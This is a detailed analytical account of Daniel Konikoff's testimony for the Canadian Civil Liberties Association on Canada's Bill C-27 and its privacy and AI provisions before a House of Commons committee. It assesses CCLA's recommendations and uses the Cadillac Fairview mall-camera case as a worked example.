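# Daniel Konikoff's testimony on Bill C-27 before the House of Commons Industry Committee

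## The bill, the committee and the witness

On 2 November 2023, Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) testified about Bill C-27 to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). The bill, short-titled the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have replaced Canada's privacy rules for business and created the country's first law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. Konikoff told the committee that the bill put commercial interests ahead of fundamental rights, and asked members to amend it. The committee had not finished amending the bill when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the bill did not become law.

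### Three laws in one bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022. Each of its three parts would have enacted a separate law.

Part 1 contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), which would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's existing private-sector privacy law. The bill's official summary, which appears in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, describes a law to protect personal information "while taking into account the need of organizations" to collect, use or disclose it. So the balance that CCLA objected to was explicit in the bill, and the government defended it openly.

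The CPPA made consent the default rule and listed exceptions. The most disputed was the legitimate interest exception in proposed subsection 18(3), which would let an organization use personal information without consent if its interest outweighed any adverse effect on the person. Andy Fillmore, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, gave the House the example of shipping goods that a customer had ordered. He added that a company could not use the exception to influence someone's behaviour or decisions, and would have to assess the effects on people before relying on it.

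The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who already oversees PIPEDA, would have enforced the CPPA with a new power to order a company to stop collecting or using personal information. The commissioner could only have recommended penalties. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal (the tribunal), a new body that Part 2 of the bill would have created, would have decided whether to impose them and heard appeals against the commissioner's orders.

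Prosecutors could also have taken some breaches to court. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* puts the highest fine at 5% of global revenue or $25 million, whichever is greater. In September 2023, Champagne told a Conservative member who pressed him on the legitimate interest exception that the penalties for abusing it "could go up to imprisonment". His answer conflicts with the Charter Statement, the legal account that the justice minister must table with every government bill. In that statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the CPPA offences carry fines and only some offences in Part 3 carry prison terms.

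Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Its main duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term that the bill as introduced left to later regulations to define. A company would have assessed for itself whether its system was high-impact. If so, it would have had to reduce the risks of harm and of "biased output", meaning output that treats a person adversely on a prohibited ground of discrimination "without justification". AIDA's general offences would have made it a crime to build an AI system with personal information known to be illegally obtained. It would also have been a crime to release a system while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the system then caused such harm. AIDA would not have applied to products under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

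The minister, Champagne or whoever succeeded him, would have enforced AIDA, with powers to demand a company's records and publish information about dangerous systems. An AI and Data Commissioner would have supported the minister by monitoring companies and ordering outside audits. CCLA and several other witnesses wanted an independent regulator because the minister was also responsible for promoting the industry. Cabinet would have set the rules for AIDA's administrative penalties, including the amounts, by regulation.

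### Why privacy and AI travelled together

Parts 1 and 2 had both appeared in an earlier bill, C-11, which the government introduced in 2020 without an AI law. In November 2022 the House leader of the New Democratic Party (NDP) asked the Speaker to split the vote on Bill C-27 under Standing Order 69.1, a rule for bills that combine unrelated matters. An opposition MP said in that debate that Part 3 referred to the CPPA only once, and only so that the two laws could share a definition of personal information (openparliament.ca, 2022).

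The government's representative replied the next day that privacy was the "unifying theme" of all three parts, and that they formed one framework for building confidence in how organizations use personal information (openparliament.ca, 2022). Champagne made the same argument to INDU a year later, calling AI, data and privacy "kind of a whole". The bill's name reflects this view. The Digital Charter was a set of government principles for trust in the data economy, which the bill was supposed to put into law.

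The opposition's account of the drafting is more convincing. AIDA did deal with illegally obtained personal information, but most of it concerned harm and discrimination by AI systems, which can occur even when all the data is lawful. The Speaker agreed at least enough to divide the second-reading question. On 28 November 2022, according to the House of Commons Journals, he put Parts 1 and 2 to one vote and AIDA to another.

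That changed little beyond how members voted. Brian Masse, the NDP member on INDU, complained in the House that the opposition was "stuck with having a separate vote" and that only the government could split the bill for separate study. The House passed both questions on 24 April 2023, by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent the whole bill to INDU.

### How a committee studies a bill

A House committee is a small group of members of Parliament (MPs) who examine a bill in detail. They begin by collecting evidence. Anyone may send in a written brief, whether or not the committee invites them to speak. Under the House of Commons guide to briefs, the general limit is ten pages. Anyone who writes more should add a summary of up to 500 words, which may be the only part that the committee has translated and sends to its members. CCLA's submission runs past 20 pages, so its presence in the public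 archive does not prove that every member read the detailed argument.

Committee members suggest witnesses, the committee chooses among them, and an invited organization normally picks its own representative. Witnesses do not usually take an oath. Under parliamentary privilege, they cannot be sued for what they tell the committee, but the privilege does not cover them if they repeat it outside the proceedings.

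In December 2021, INDU set the speaking times for its hearings. Under the motions in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting*, each witness gets five minutes for an opening statement. The first questioner from each party then gets six minutes, in the order Conservative, Liberal, Bloc Québécois, NDP. In later rounds, the Conservatives and Liberals each get two five-minute turns, and the Bloc and the NDP each get one turn of two and a half minutes.

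Six organizations appeared together on 2 November, so their opening statements alone could take half an hour. Two full rounds of questions would add 49 minutes, which all six had to share. Members decide whom to ask and about what, so a witness may never get to return to their best point if it interests no member.

After hearing witnesses, the committee begins clause-by-clause consideration, when members debate and vote on each clause and any amendments. A witness can propose wording for an amendment, but only an MP can move it. House lawyers draft the amendment in both official languages, and procedural clerks advise on whether it is admissible. Amendments must stay within the bill's principle and scope, which are fixed by the second-reading vote. CCLA's request to extend AIDA from private companies to public bodies would have had to meet that requirement.

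INDU also chose to study the bill in order. At the first meeting of the study, Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, said that the next meetings would deal mainly with privacy and that the committee would return to AIDA later. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-27*, a law firm's summary from that autumn, reported a plan for thirteen meetings, but INDU held 34, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. Konikoff appeared at the eighth, during the privacy phase, with a submission in which more than half the recommendations concerned AI.

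### CCLA and its representative

CCLA is an independent national organization, founded in 1964, that works on civil liberties issues, including privacy, criminal justice and equality, through research, advocacy and litigation. It campaigned on Bill C-27 before the committee began its study. In July 2023 it launched a petition for AI rules that put human rights first, and Konikoff (2023) called the bill "empty legislation in search of substance" in an opinion piece for *The Hill Times*, an Ottawa political newspaper.

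Konikoff had recently become interim director of CCLA's Privacy, Technology and Surveillance Program. The University of Toronto's centre for criminology and sociolegal studies announced the appointment on 9 June 2023 in *CrimSL PhD candidate Daniel Konikoff at CCLA* (Doherty, 2023). The notice describes him as a doctoral candidate supervised by Beatrice Jauregui. His first task at CCLA was a submission to a Senate committee about provisions in a budget bill that would further entrench political parties' exemption from meaningful national privacy law. Neither the notice nor the committee's witness list identifies him as a lawyer, and his research field is the social study of law and crime.

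The brief on Bill C-27 names Konikoff and two lawyers on its cover: Tashi Alford-Duguid, a staff lawyer, and Noa Mendelsohn Aviv, CCLA's executive director and general counsel. All three had also signed the Senate submission in May. Konikoff's testimony is therefore best read as CCLA's position, which he had helped to write, rather than as one expert's opinion.

### From introduction to hearing

| Date | Event |
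| --- | --- |
| 16 June 2022 | Champagne introduces Bill C-27 |
| 24 April 2023 | The House passes second reading and refers the bill to INDU |
| 12 September 2023 | CCLA completes its brief, with 23 recommendations |
| 26 September 2023 | Champagne appears at INDU's first meeting on the bill and announces amendments |
| 2 November 2023 | Konikoff testifies at meeting 94 |

CCLA wrote its brief before the minister announced any amendments, and Konikoff testified after. The brief therefore addresses the bill as Champagne introduced it. Its first recommendation was that Parliament recognize privacy as a fundamental human right in the CPPA. Two weeks later, Champagne promised an amendment to recognize a fundamental right to privacy.

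The testimony is harder to place because Champagne only described the amendments to the committee on 26 September. Masse interrupted the meeting to ask whether legal text existed, and Champagne said that the government would table it at clause-by-clause. Two days later INDU adopted a motion for the drafts, as the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) acknowledged in a letter to the chair. Masse told the committee that members particularly wanted the three privacy amendments, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The committee received the text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November, according to *Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. Konikoff had already testified by then, and had opened his statement by mentioning "procedural hurdles" that made it difficult to speak fully about the bill and its possible amendments.

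### What survives

Most of the evidence about this episode comes from three kinds of document, which people have confused with one another from the start. On 22 September 2023, before Konikoff had testified, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body, published a short item headlined *Advocacy group critical of Bill C-27 in parliamentary testimony* (2023). The item's quotation about privacy rights "placed below commercial interests" comes from the written brief.

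A written brief is the best guide to an organization's considered views. In *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*, Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) could cite section numbers and propose deletions line by line, which nobody can do in a five-minute speech. But opponents had no chance to reply within the brief.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 094* (2023) contains the opening statements and the exchanges that followed, so it shows which points Konikoff put first and how he defended them when members challenged him. "Evidence" is Parliament's word for an edited and revised transcript, and a recording of the meeting exists for anyone who needs the exact words. Members had limited time for questions, so if a recommendation never came up, the most likely reason is that nobody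 used their time on it. Its absence doesn't show whether members agreed with it.

A minister can promise in general terms to recognize a right, but a draft amendment has to state where the right appears and which law it governs, so it can be compared with what CCLA had asked for. A draft shows only what the government was prepared to propose on a given date. Adoption was up to the committee, where the other parties had votes and amendments of their own.

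## The written brief and its 23 recommendations

CCLA mainly objected that the bill weighed privacy against business interests and let businesses do much of the weighing. Based on that objection, Konikoff and colleagues made nine recommendations on the CPPA, one on the tribunal and thirteen on AIDA. They offered the AIDA amendments as a fallback "if Parliament is not going to scrap AIDA entirely".

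The bill's first-reading text supports most of the AIDA criticisms. The CPPA recommendations are less reliable. Several are based on a misreading of the clause they would change, and at least two would probably have weakened protections that CCLA wanted to strengthen.

| No. | Provision | Change CCLA asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Preamble; CPPA s. 5 | Recognize privacy as a fundamental human right |
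| 2, 3 | CPPA s. 2(1) | Give examples of personal information; add a category of sensitive information |
| 4–6 | CPPA s. 12(2) | Delete factors (b), (c) and (e); drop the cost and benefit comparison from (d) |
| 7, 8 | CPPA ss. 18(2)(d), 18(3) | Delete both |
| 9 | CPPA s. 75(f) | Delete |
| 10 | Tribunal act ss. 6(1), 15(4), 21 | End the minister's role in appointments, restrict private hearings, allow appeals |
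| 11 | AIDA s. 4 | Recognize privacy as a fundamental human right |
| 12, 13 | AIDA s. 5(1) | Widen "harm" to cover immaterial harm, group harm and biased output |
| 14, 16 | AIDA ss. 5(1), 36(a) | Delete "without justification" and cabinet's power to define it |
| 15, 18 | AIDA ss. 5(1), 7 | Define high-impact systems in the Act; have outside assessors classify systems |
| 17 | AIDA ss. 13–21 | Create an independent regulator, or share oversight with the Privacy Commissioner |
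| 19 | AIDA s. 11 | Extend transparency duties to all AI systems |
| 20–22 | AIDA ss. 3(2), 4, title of Part 1 | Cover national security bodies and the public sector |
| 23 | AIDA, new provision | Require periodic parliamentary review and annual reports |

### Privacy as a right

CCLA complained, incorrectly, that the preamble mentioned a right to privacy but the CPPA itself did not. The CPPA's purpose clause, section 5, refers to "the right of privacy of individuals" alongside the need of organizations to use personal information for reasonable purposes. PIPEDA's purpose clause already paired the two in almost the same words.

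Section 5 lacked the word "fundamental" and any rule about which side should win. Adding the word could have had some effect, because section 109 required the Privacy Commissioner to take the Act's purpose into account. But recommendation 1 would have left the needs of organizations in the same sentence. CCLA had a good reason to want the right in a statute, because section 8 of the Charter is little help to a customer in a dispute with a company. It protects people against unreasonable intrusion by the state, as Department of Justice Canada explained.

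The CPPA defined personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Recommendation 2 would have added examples, such as location data and online identifiers, from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Recommendation 3, which mattered more, would have added a list of sensitive information that included health, financial, genetic and biometric data. Several duties in the CPPA, including how strongly a company had to protect information, depended on how sensitive the information was, but the CPPA expressly classed only minors' information as sensitive. CCLA argued that without the list, companies might take sensitive information less seriously than they should.

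### The section 12 test

Section 12, which the brief describes as containing "consent exemptions", actually limited companies to handling personal information only for purposes, and in ways, that a reasonable person would think appropriate, "whether or not consent is required under this Act". A company had to pass this test even if it had a customer's full consent or relied on an exception to consent. PIPEDA has a shorter version in section 5(3).

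Section 12(2) listed five factors for applying the test:

- the sensitivity of the information
- whether the company's purposes were legitimate business needs
- how effectively the collection or use met those needs
- whether the company had less intrusive means at comparable cost and benefit
- whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits.

Recommendations 4 and 6 would have deleted the factors on business need, effectiveness and proportionality. CCLA read these factors as permissions for business, but a company could fail on any of them. Without them, nobody would have had to ask whether a company needed the data or whether the intrusion was out of proportion to the gain. The commissioner could still have considered these questions under the general test, but there is no obvious reason to make that optional. Recommendation 5 would have worked as CCLA intended, by requiring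 a company to consider a less intrusive method even if it cost more.

CCLA also missed a better criticism of section 94, which listed the breaches that could lead to a penalty from the tribunal. The list included the duties in section 12 to record purposes, but not the duty to have appropriate ones. For a breach of that duty alone, the commissioner could order a company to stop but could not recommend a penalty.

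### Exceptions to consent

Section 18(1) let a company collect or use personal information without someone's knowledge or consent for certain business activities, such as supplying a product the person had requested or keeping a network secure. Paragraph 18(2)(d) added "any other prescribed activity", which let cabinet add activities by regulation. Even then, a company could rely on the exception only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use and the company was not trying to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. Recommendation 7 would have removed cabinet's open-ended power to add activities.

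The same two conditions applied to the legitimate interest exception in 18(3), though CCLA's quotation from that subsection stops just before them. Besides assessing the effects on people, the company had to take reasonable steps to reduce them and keep a record that the commissioner could demand. Section 62 required it to publish a description of the activities concerned. CCLA warned that companies might equate "legitimate interest" with "maximizing profit", and gave two examples of unclear data use: sharing data with third-party buyers and building customer profiles for advertising. Section 18 covered collection and use but not disclosure, so it would not have permitted the sharing. The ban on influencing decisions would normally have applied to the profiles.

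CCLA was right that the company would have done the balancing, and that nobody outside would have checked the result unless the commissioner asked. But recommendation 8 would have deleted the whole subsection, which is hard to reconcile with CCLA's use of European law as a model. According to transcripts on openparliament.ca, one witness told INDU that legitimate interest is one of six legal bases for processing data and "is not meant to be an exception", while another generally supported the bill's new exceptions as similar to the GDPR's. CCLA could instead have asked that companies file their assessments with the commissioner before using the data.

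CCLA understated its case on de-identified data. It described section 75 as setting out when businesses could use such data, but the section banned them from using it to re-identify people, with six exceptions. The last exception, "in any other prescribed circumstance", would have let cabinet authorize re-identification by regulation, and recommendation 9 would have removed that power.

### The tribunal

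Recommendation 10 dealt with appointments, private hearings and appeals. Cabinet would have appointed three to six tribunal members on the minister's recommendation, and CCLA argued that this blurred the line between those responsible for the law and those enforcing it. The bill offered some protection by requiring at least three members to have experience in information and privacy law and allowing cabinet to remove members only for cause. But the minister would still have chosen whom to recommend, including for reappointment.

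Hearings were to be public by default, but the tribunal could close one if it thought a public hearing was not in the public interest, or if the need to protect confidential information outweighed openness. CCLA wanted a judge to approve any decision to keep a "ruling" private. That wording confuses hearings with rulings, since section 18 of the tribunal act already required the tribunal to publish its decisions and reasons. Section 19 left a more serious gap by letting the tribunal make rules about whether to name the company involved.

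CCLA was correct that section 21 ruled out appeals, but it did not mention the exception for "judicial review under the Federal Courts Act", which would still have let a company or complainant go to court. In judicial review, a judge normally asks whether a decision was reasonable and the process fair, and sends a flawed decision back. On appeal, a court can usually correct a legal error and substitute its own result. Deleting section 21, as CCLA proposed, would not have created a right of appeal, because in Canada that right has to come from a statute.

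### What AIDA counted as harm

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. Its purpose clause referred to trade in AI systems and to preventing serious harm. The word "privacy" appeared in the Act only in the names of other laws and of the Privacy Commissioner. Recommendation 11 would have added a fundamental right to privacy to the purpose clause. Recommendation 12 would have extended the definition of harm to "material or immaterial" injury, including threats to privacy, dignity and autonomy. CCLA took the phrase "material or immaterial" from the European Union's draft AI Act.

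CCLA drew its reasoning for recommendation 12 from Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) examined what she calls risk regulation, meaning laws that accept a technology and try to reduce its dangers, usually through impact assessments. She argued that this method is a poor fit for harms to autonomy, dignity, privacy and equality, partly because they are hard to quantify. AIDA closely matches her description, because under it a company would have assessed its system, taken measures against the risks and monitored whether those measures worked.

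But Kaminski also cited the draft EU law as an example of the same light-touch approach. Adopting its definition of harm would have required companies to assess more things, without answering her further question of whether some systems should be used at all. CCLA did not discuss this problem.

Recommendation 13 had two parts. First, CCLA wanted the definition of harm to include harm to groups. If facial recognition misidentifies people of one race more often, the extra risk to any one person may be small and hard to prove, even though the pattern across the group is clear. The government seems to have agreed in principle. Its companion document on AIDA, as quoted by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, called for action against discriminatory outcomes "for individuals and groups". But AIDA's definitions of harm and biased output referred only to an individual.

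CCLA also asked for biased output to count as a harm in itself. Section 8 already required companies to mitigate the risk of "harm or biased output", but other provisions covered only harm. A company had to notify the minister only of material harm, and the minister could order it to stop using a system only where there was a serious risk of imminent harm. A biased hiring tool might have counted as harmful because it caused economic loss, but a system that gave some users worse search results because of their religion might not have.

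### Can biased output be justified?

AIDA's definition of biased output covered direct and indirect differences in treatment on grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act such as race, sex, age or disability. Recommendation 14 would have deleted the words "without justification" from the definition. CCLA called the phrase "anti-rights" and found it difficult to imagine anything that could justify a biased output.

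Section 15 of the Canadian Human Rights Act already lets an employer defend a genuine job requirement, and a service provider defend a genuine reason for treating someone differently, if accommodating the person would cause undue hardship in terms of health, safety and cost. For example, an airline might use software to reject pilot applicants whose eyesight falls below a safety standard. The software differentiates on the ground of disability, but the airline may well be acting lawfully. Under recommendation 14, the software's output would still have counted as biased. AIDA would not have banned the software for that reason, but if the system was high-impact, the airline would have had to mitigate the standard's effects, even if the standard was lawful.

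Recommendation 16 is easier to defend. The bill's drafters borrowed the list of grounds from the Canadian Human Rights Act but not its test for justification. Section 36(a) let cabinet decide what counted as justification, and CCLA feared that companies would use "pre-approved" reasons to hide discrimination. Referring to section 15 in the definition would have addressed that concern while still allowing lawful distinctions.

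### High-impact systems and the case for flexibility

CCLA concluded in its brief that "there is hardly any law to amend". The bill left the definition of high-impact systems to future regulations, and CCLA asked whether the term meant the systems that did the most harm, affected the most people or had the most business users. The duty to reduce risks also applied "in accordance with the regulations", which did not exist.

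The government defended this as a way to keep up with AI. Champagne's office had told *The Hill Times* that the bill offered "a flexible framework" for standards and regulations that could change with the technology. The preamble called for an "agile regulatory framework" that would help organizations comply and innovate. In the second-reading debate, as recorded on openparliament.ca, an MP supporting the bill also stressed responsible innovation. The argument had some merit, since cabinet can change a regulation without waiting for Parliament. CCLA itself cited the emergence of generative AI since the bill's introduction as a sign of how fast the field was moving.

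CCLA answered that having no rules yet does not make a law agile. Cabinet can weaken a regulation as quickly as it can strengthen one, and MPs and civil society have less chance to examine it. The concern about scrutiny is somewhat overstated, since federal departments normally publish draft regulations for comment, although MPs do not vote on them. CCLA had the better argument on the definition of high-impact systems, because members were voting on duties without knowing who would owe them. The case for regulations is much stronger for technical detail, such as how to test a system. Parliament could have put the main classes of system in the Act and let cabinet add to them.

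CCLA used the draft EU law's levels of risk as its model. That draft banned "unacceptable" uses such as social scoring, required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before use, imposed transparency duties on limited-risk systems and left the rest unregulated. In Recommendation 15, CCLA went further and asked for "similar conformity assessment procedures" for limited and lower-impact systems too. The recommendation is also loosely drafted. One of its proposed categories is "low high-impact systems", and adding "unacceptable systems" to the definitions would not have banned them without a separate prohibition.

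A company assessing its own system under section 7 would have had to keep a record of its reasons, which the minister could demand, and a breach would have been an offence. But a company that classified its system as low-impact would not have had to publish a description of it, so outsiders could hardly have challenged the classification. Recommendation 18 would have had an independent assessor decide instead. CCLA did not say who would pay for the assessments or whether every minor AI tool would need one, and the cost could have been considerable.

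### Oversight and transparency

Even with the proposed AI and Data Commissioner, AIDA's enforcement would have remained under the minister who promoted the industry. Under section 33, the minister "may designate" a senior official of the department as commissioner, so the post was optional and its holder would have worked for the minister. Recommendation 17 was to create an independent regulator or give a shared role to the Privacy Commissioner, who does not report to the minister.

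Recommendation 19 would have extended AIDA's publication duties from high-impact systems to all AI systems, and added explanations of how a system reached its decisions, what data had trained it and how accurate it was. CCLA argued that people cannot complain about a system if they do not know that a company is using it. The brief does not mention that section 63 of the CPPA already covered part of this by letting people ask for the main reasons behind an automated decision that significantly affected them. However, they would have had to know about the decision first, and the section gave them no right to refuse automation. CCLA calls for a chance to opt out in the text of the brief, but not in the numbered recommendation.

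Recommendation 23 was to add periodic reviews and annual reports to AIDA. The bill had neither for AIDA, although AIDA dealt with a faster-moving subject than the CPPA, which provided for a parliamentary review every five years and an annual report from the commissioner.

### Police, security agencies and Clearview AI

CCLA argued that a law covering only businesses would not address how governments acquire and use AI. It gave two examples: the immigration department's decision to revoke a Black woman's refugee status, in which misused facial recognition played a part, and the tools that the RCMP, Canada's federal police, used to investigate people's devices. Earlier, the brief cited Clearview AI as an example of harm to privacy. The company unlawfully collected three billion facial images from social networking sites, and Canadian police forces used its system. AIDA could have applied to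 a company like Clearview AI, but not to police who used its system.

AIDA made it an offence to use illegally obtained personal information, but only if someone had obtained the information by committing an offence. The CPPA did not make collection without consent an offence, so unless the company had broken some other law, it could have built a system from those images without committing this AIDA offence. This gap supports the complaint that AIDA gave privacy little protection of its own, though CCLA did not point it out.

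Recommendation 20 would have deleted section 3(2), which excluded products under the control of the defence minister and the intelligence chiefs. That deletion alone would have extended coverage to some contractors' products but not to the agencies, because section 3(1) separately excluded every federal institution covered by the Privacy Act, the law on how the federal government handles personal information. CCLA did not ask for section 3(1) to be deleted. Recommendations 21 and 22, on the purpose clause and on wording throughout the bill, show that CCLA wanted the agencies covered, but a drafter would have had to notice that section 3(1) also needed to change.

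### The petition

Most of the eight demands in the petition attached to the brief match the recommendations. The two with no counterpart among the 23 are more money for the Privacy Commissioner's office and a moratorium on facial recognition in Canadian industries until Parliament had a proper framework for it. The moratorium comes closer than any of the recommendations to Kaminski's question about whether to use a technology at all. The petition also called for moving oversight of AIDA entirely to the Privacy Commissioner, while recommendation 17 would have allowed shared oversight.

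The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) presented the petition signatures as evidence that "the public wants it, too". The brief lists over 6,500 signatures, and CCLA's web summary lists over 7,000. They show that the campaign had supporters, but they are weak evidence of national opinion because the signers were self-selected.

### A worked example: the mall cameras

In 2018 Cadillac Fairview, a large property company, ran cameras inside the digital directories of 12 Canadian shopping malls. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), software briefly captured the face of anyone in view, converted it into a string of numbers and estimated the person's age range and gender. The company said it wanted to study foot traffic and visitor demographics. The case became public after someone posted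 a photograph of a directory screen showing the word "FaceEncoder". The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2018), which had campaigned against the cameras, credited "our collective efforts" when the company gave them up.

The brief says that Cadillac Fairview collected five million "photos". The commissioners encouraged that reading with a news release, *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers' Images* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2020). In their full findings, they reported more precisely that a contractor had stored about five million numerical representations of faces for no apparent purpose, and that investigators had found no evidence that anyone had used them to identify shoppers. Cadillac Fairview told CTV News that these representations "are not faces". The commissioners nevertheless treated them as sensitive biometric information and found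 that the company needed express opt-in consent. The company refused to commit to obtaining such consent in future, and Warburton (2020), in *Canada privacy agency raps mall owner for illegally collecting shoppers' personal data*, reported that it received no financial penalty.

Under the CPPA as drafted, the company would probably have lost again, and at greater cost. It could have claimed a legitimate interest in counting visitors, but that exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection, and the commissioners had found that nobody using a mall directory would. Collection without valid consent could have brought a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher, unless the company proved due diligence. The commissioner could also have ordered the company to comply, instead of asking for a promise. AIDA would have added little, because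 the company would have judged for itself whether the system was high-impact, under criteria that did not yet exist, and the act's definition of harm did not include loss of privacy.

CCLA's amendments would have changed the privacy case against the company less than one might expect. Listing biometric data as sensitive would have strengthened the argument for express consent, although the company could still have argued that nobody could be identified from its numbers. Deleting the legitimate interest exception would have removed a defence that was likely to fail anyway. Recommendation 4 would have weakened the case somewhat, because the simplest objection to storing five million face records for no apparent purpose is that the company had no business need for them.

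The larger change would have come under AIDA. An outside assessor would have classified the system, privacy would have counted among the harms to assess, and the company would have had to publish a description even if the system was not high-impact. However, section 11 required the company to publish that description on a website, and the commissioners had already found that a 5,000-word online privacy policy was no use to someone using a mall directory.

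## The hearing of 2 November 2023

Konikoff spoke first. He praised the government for trying to modernize the law, then named three amendments from CCLA's brief that he said Parliament had to adopt. According to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, the first would recognize privacy as a human right in both the CPPA and AIDA, along with equality rights in the face of "data discrimination and algorithmic bias". The second would define sensitive information to include biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints. The third would cut back the exceptions to consent in section 18 of the CPPA, which he called "by and large, an affront to meaningful consent".

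Each of the three requests combined several of the brief's recommendations. The request for equality rights went slightly beyond the brief, whose 23 recommendations would have widened AIDA's definitions of harm and biased output but would not have added a right to equality.

Konikoff argued that the consent exceptions would "trickle down" to AIDA, because companies could feed data collected without consent into AI systems. Brenda McPhail, an academic at McMaster University, had made the same point a week earlier, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 092* (2023). She said the CPPA "turns the tap" for AIDA on or off.

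He left AIDA's narrow idea of harm, its weak transparency rules and its exclusion of national security bodies to the brief, and offered to discuss them if members asked. He did not mention two of CCLA's better arguments, the missing definition of high-impact systems and the need for an independent regulator. That was a reasonable choice for a meeting in the privacy phase of the study. He closed by saying that AIDA needed "fundamental rethinking" if it was not to be "scrapped outright, reset or just separated from this bill", but did not say which option he preferred.

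### Biometrics and the Right2YourFace letter

Konikoff told members that facial recognition was in use everywhere from law enforcement to shopping malls, often without people's knowledge. He referred them to the Right2YourFace Coalition, to which CCLA belonged. CCLA and three of the other five organizations on the panel had signed the coalition's *Joint letter on Bill C-27’s impact on oversight of facial recognition technology*.

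The letter explains why he wanted changes to both acts. The CPPA would have governed how a company collected and used the large set of face images that a facial recognition system needs, while AIDA would have governed the system itself. The coalition therefore wanted the CPPA to give biometric data special protection and AIDA to list facial recognition as high-impact. It gave the example of a grocery store's seemingly harmless coupon system, which becomes a concern if the store uses customers' faces to decide who gets which coupon.

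The coalition also wanted AIDA to cover collective harm, because facial recognition is less accurate for racialized people, children, elders and disabled people, among others. The coalition misread section 12 of the CPPA as an exception to consent, as CCLA's brief had.

Konikoff overstated the problem when he said that the lack of a definition let private interests interpret sensitivity "as they see fit". Companies would have made the first judgment, but the Privacy Commissioner could have overruled them. In the Cadillac Fairview case, the commissioners had treated numerical records of faces as sensitive without any statutory list. A list would still have been worth having, because companies would have known before an investigation which information counted as sensitive.

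No member asked Konikoff about biometrics. Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked at length about sensitive information, but he focused on children's data and questioned Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, a digital rights group, and Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada. Polsky supported categories that Parliament could expand, and warned that nobody could write an exhaustive list.

### Should privacy outrank business needs?

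Rick Perkins, a Conservative, asked whether the CPPA's purpose clause needed wording that made privacy "superior" to an organization's need for data. Konikoff had made almost exactly this complaint in his opening statement. But he replied that his main "gripe" was that AIDA lacked a fundamental right to privacy, commended the minister's proposed amendment to the CPPA, and said he would need a moment to review the language. Perkins moved on to another witness.

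Perkins had raised the same issue on 24 October with Daniel Therrien, a former privacy commissioner, who gave a full answer. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 091* (2023), Therrien says that privacy and innovation rarely conflict, but that privacy should take precedence when they do. He wanted to write this into section 12, so that the commissioner and the courts would weigh the two in each case, and to add penalties for breaching that section's main duty. Recognition in the purpose clause alone would have changed neither section 12 nor the penalties.

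### Consent fatigue

Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, asked how Konikoff would deal with consent fatigue, in which people who face constant requests for consent agree without reading them. Konikoff replied with a view of how people should behave, saying he didn't think consent "should be something that we can be fatigued of". He acknowledged that privacy policies were boring and that it was hard to get people to engage with them. Van Bynen pointed out that people were already agreeing to policies they hadn't read, which let companies do what they liked with the data.

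The chair, Joël Lightbound, returned to the subject near the end, using time that Brian Masse of the NDP had given him. Lightbound, a Liberal and a lawyer, called online consent "a bit overrated" because users have so little power against companies, and admitted that he didn't read the terms himself. He compared the legislator's role to setting fair terms between landlords and tenants, and asked what the bill needed to strike that balance. Konikoff offered ideas that companies could adopt without any change to the bill. He suggested that industry write more readable policies, and mentioned Jonathan Obar, a York University scholar working on user-friendly consent, and the idea of using memes to explain an app's terms to teenagers.

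Other witnesses had better answers. Yuka Sai, a lawyer at the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a consumer group, said that industry used the idea of consent fatigue to justify removing consent, when it should be finding easier ways for people to manage their choices. Hatfield proposed a simple privacy slider that people could adjust after using a service for a while. Sam Andrey of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, wanted protections to apply by default. The bill put no limits on sending data to China, for example, and he thought people shouldn't have to read TikTok's privacy policy to learn that their data might be sent there.

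Industry does use the argument. Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer who advises large companies, had told the committee on 24 October that the law should rely less on consent and protect people in other ways, such as documented risk assessments backed by penalties. But some of the bill's strongest critics also distrusted consent. Jim Balsillie, founder of the Centre for Digital Rights, said that asking people to agree to notices created a "pseudo-compliance system", according to the committee's *Evidence, Number 093* (2023).

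This is a difficulty for CCLA, because removing exceptions would mean more consent requests for people who already ignore them. The bill's closest equivalent to Lightbound's landlord and tenant rules was section 12, which limited what a company could do even with a customer's consent. Konikoff could have asked members to strengthen it, but CCLA's brief had proposed deleting three of the section's five factors.

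### The exceptions in section 18

Van Bynen also asked about cabinet's power to add exceptions under paragraph 18(2)(d). CCLA wanted to delete it, while the Privacy Commissioner would have kept it but required any added activity to be necessary for a specific purpose. Konikoff called the wording "frustratingly vague" and said Parliament could either remove it or restrict it more clearly. This was his most flexible answer of the day. He still opposed large carve-outs for activities "to be added later on", though the commissioner's version would have let cabinet add some.

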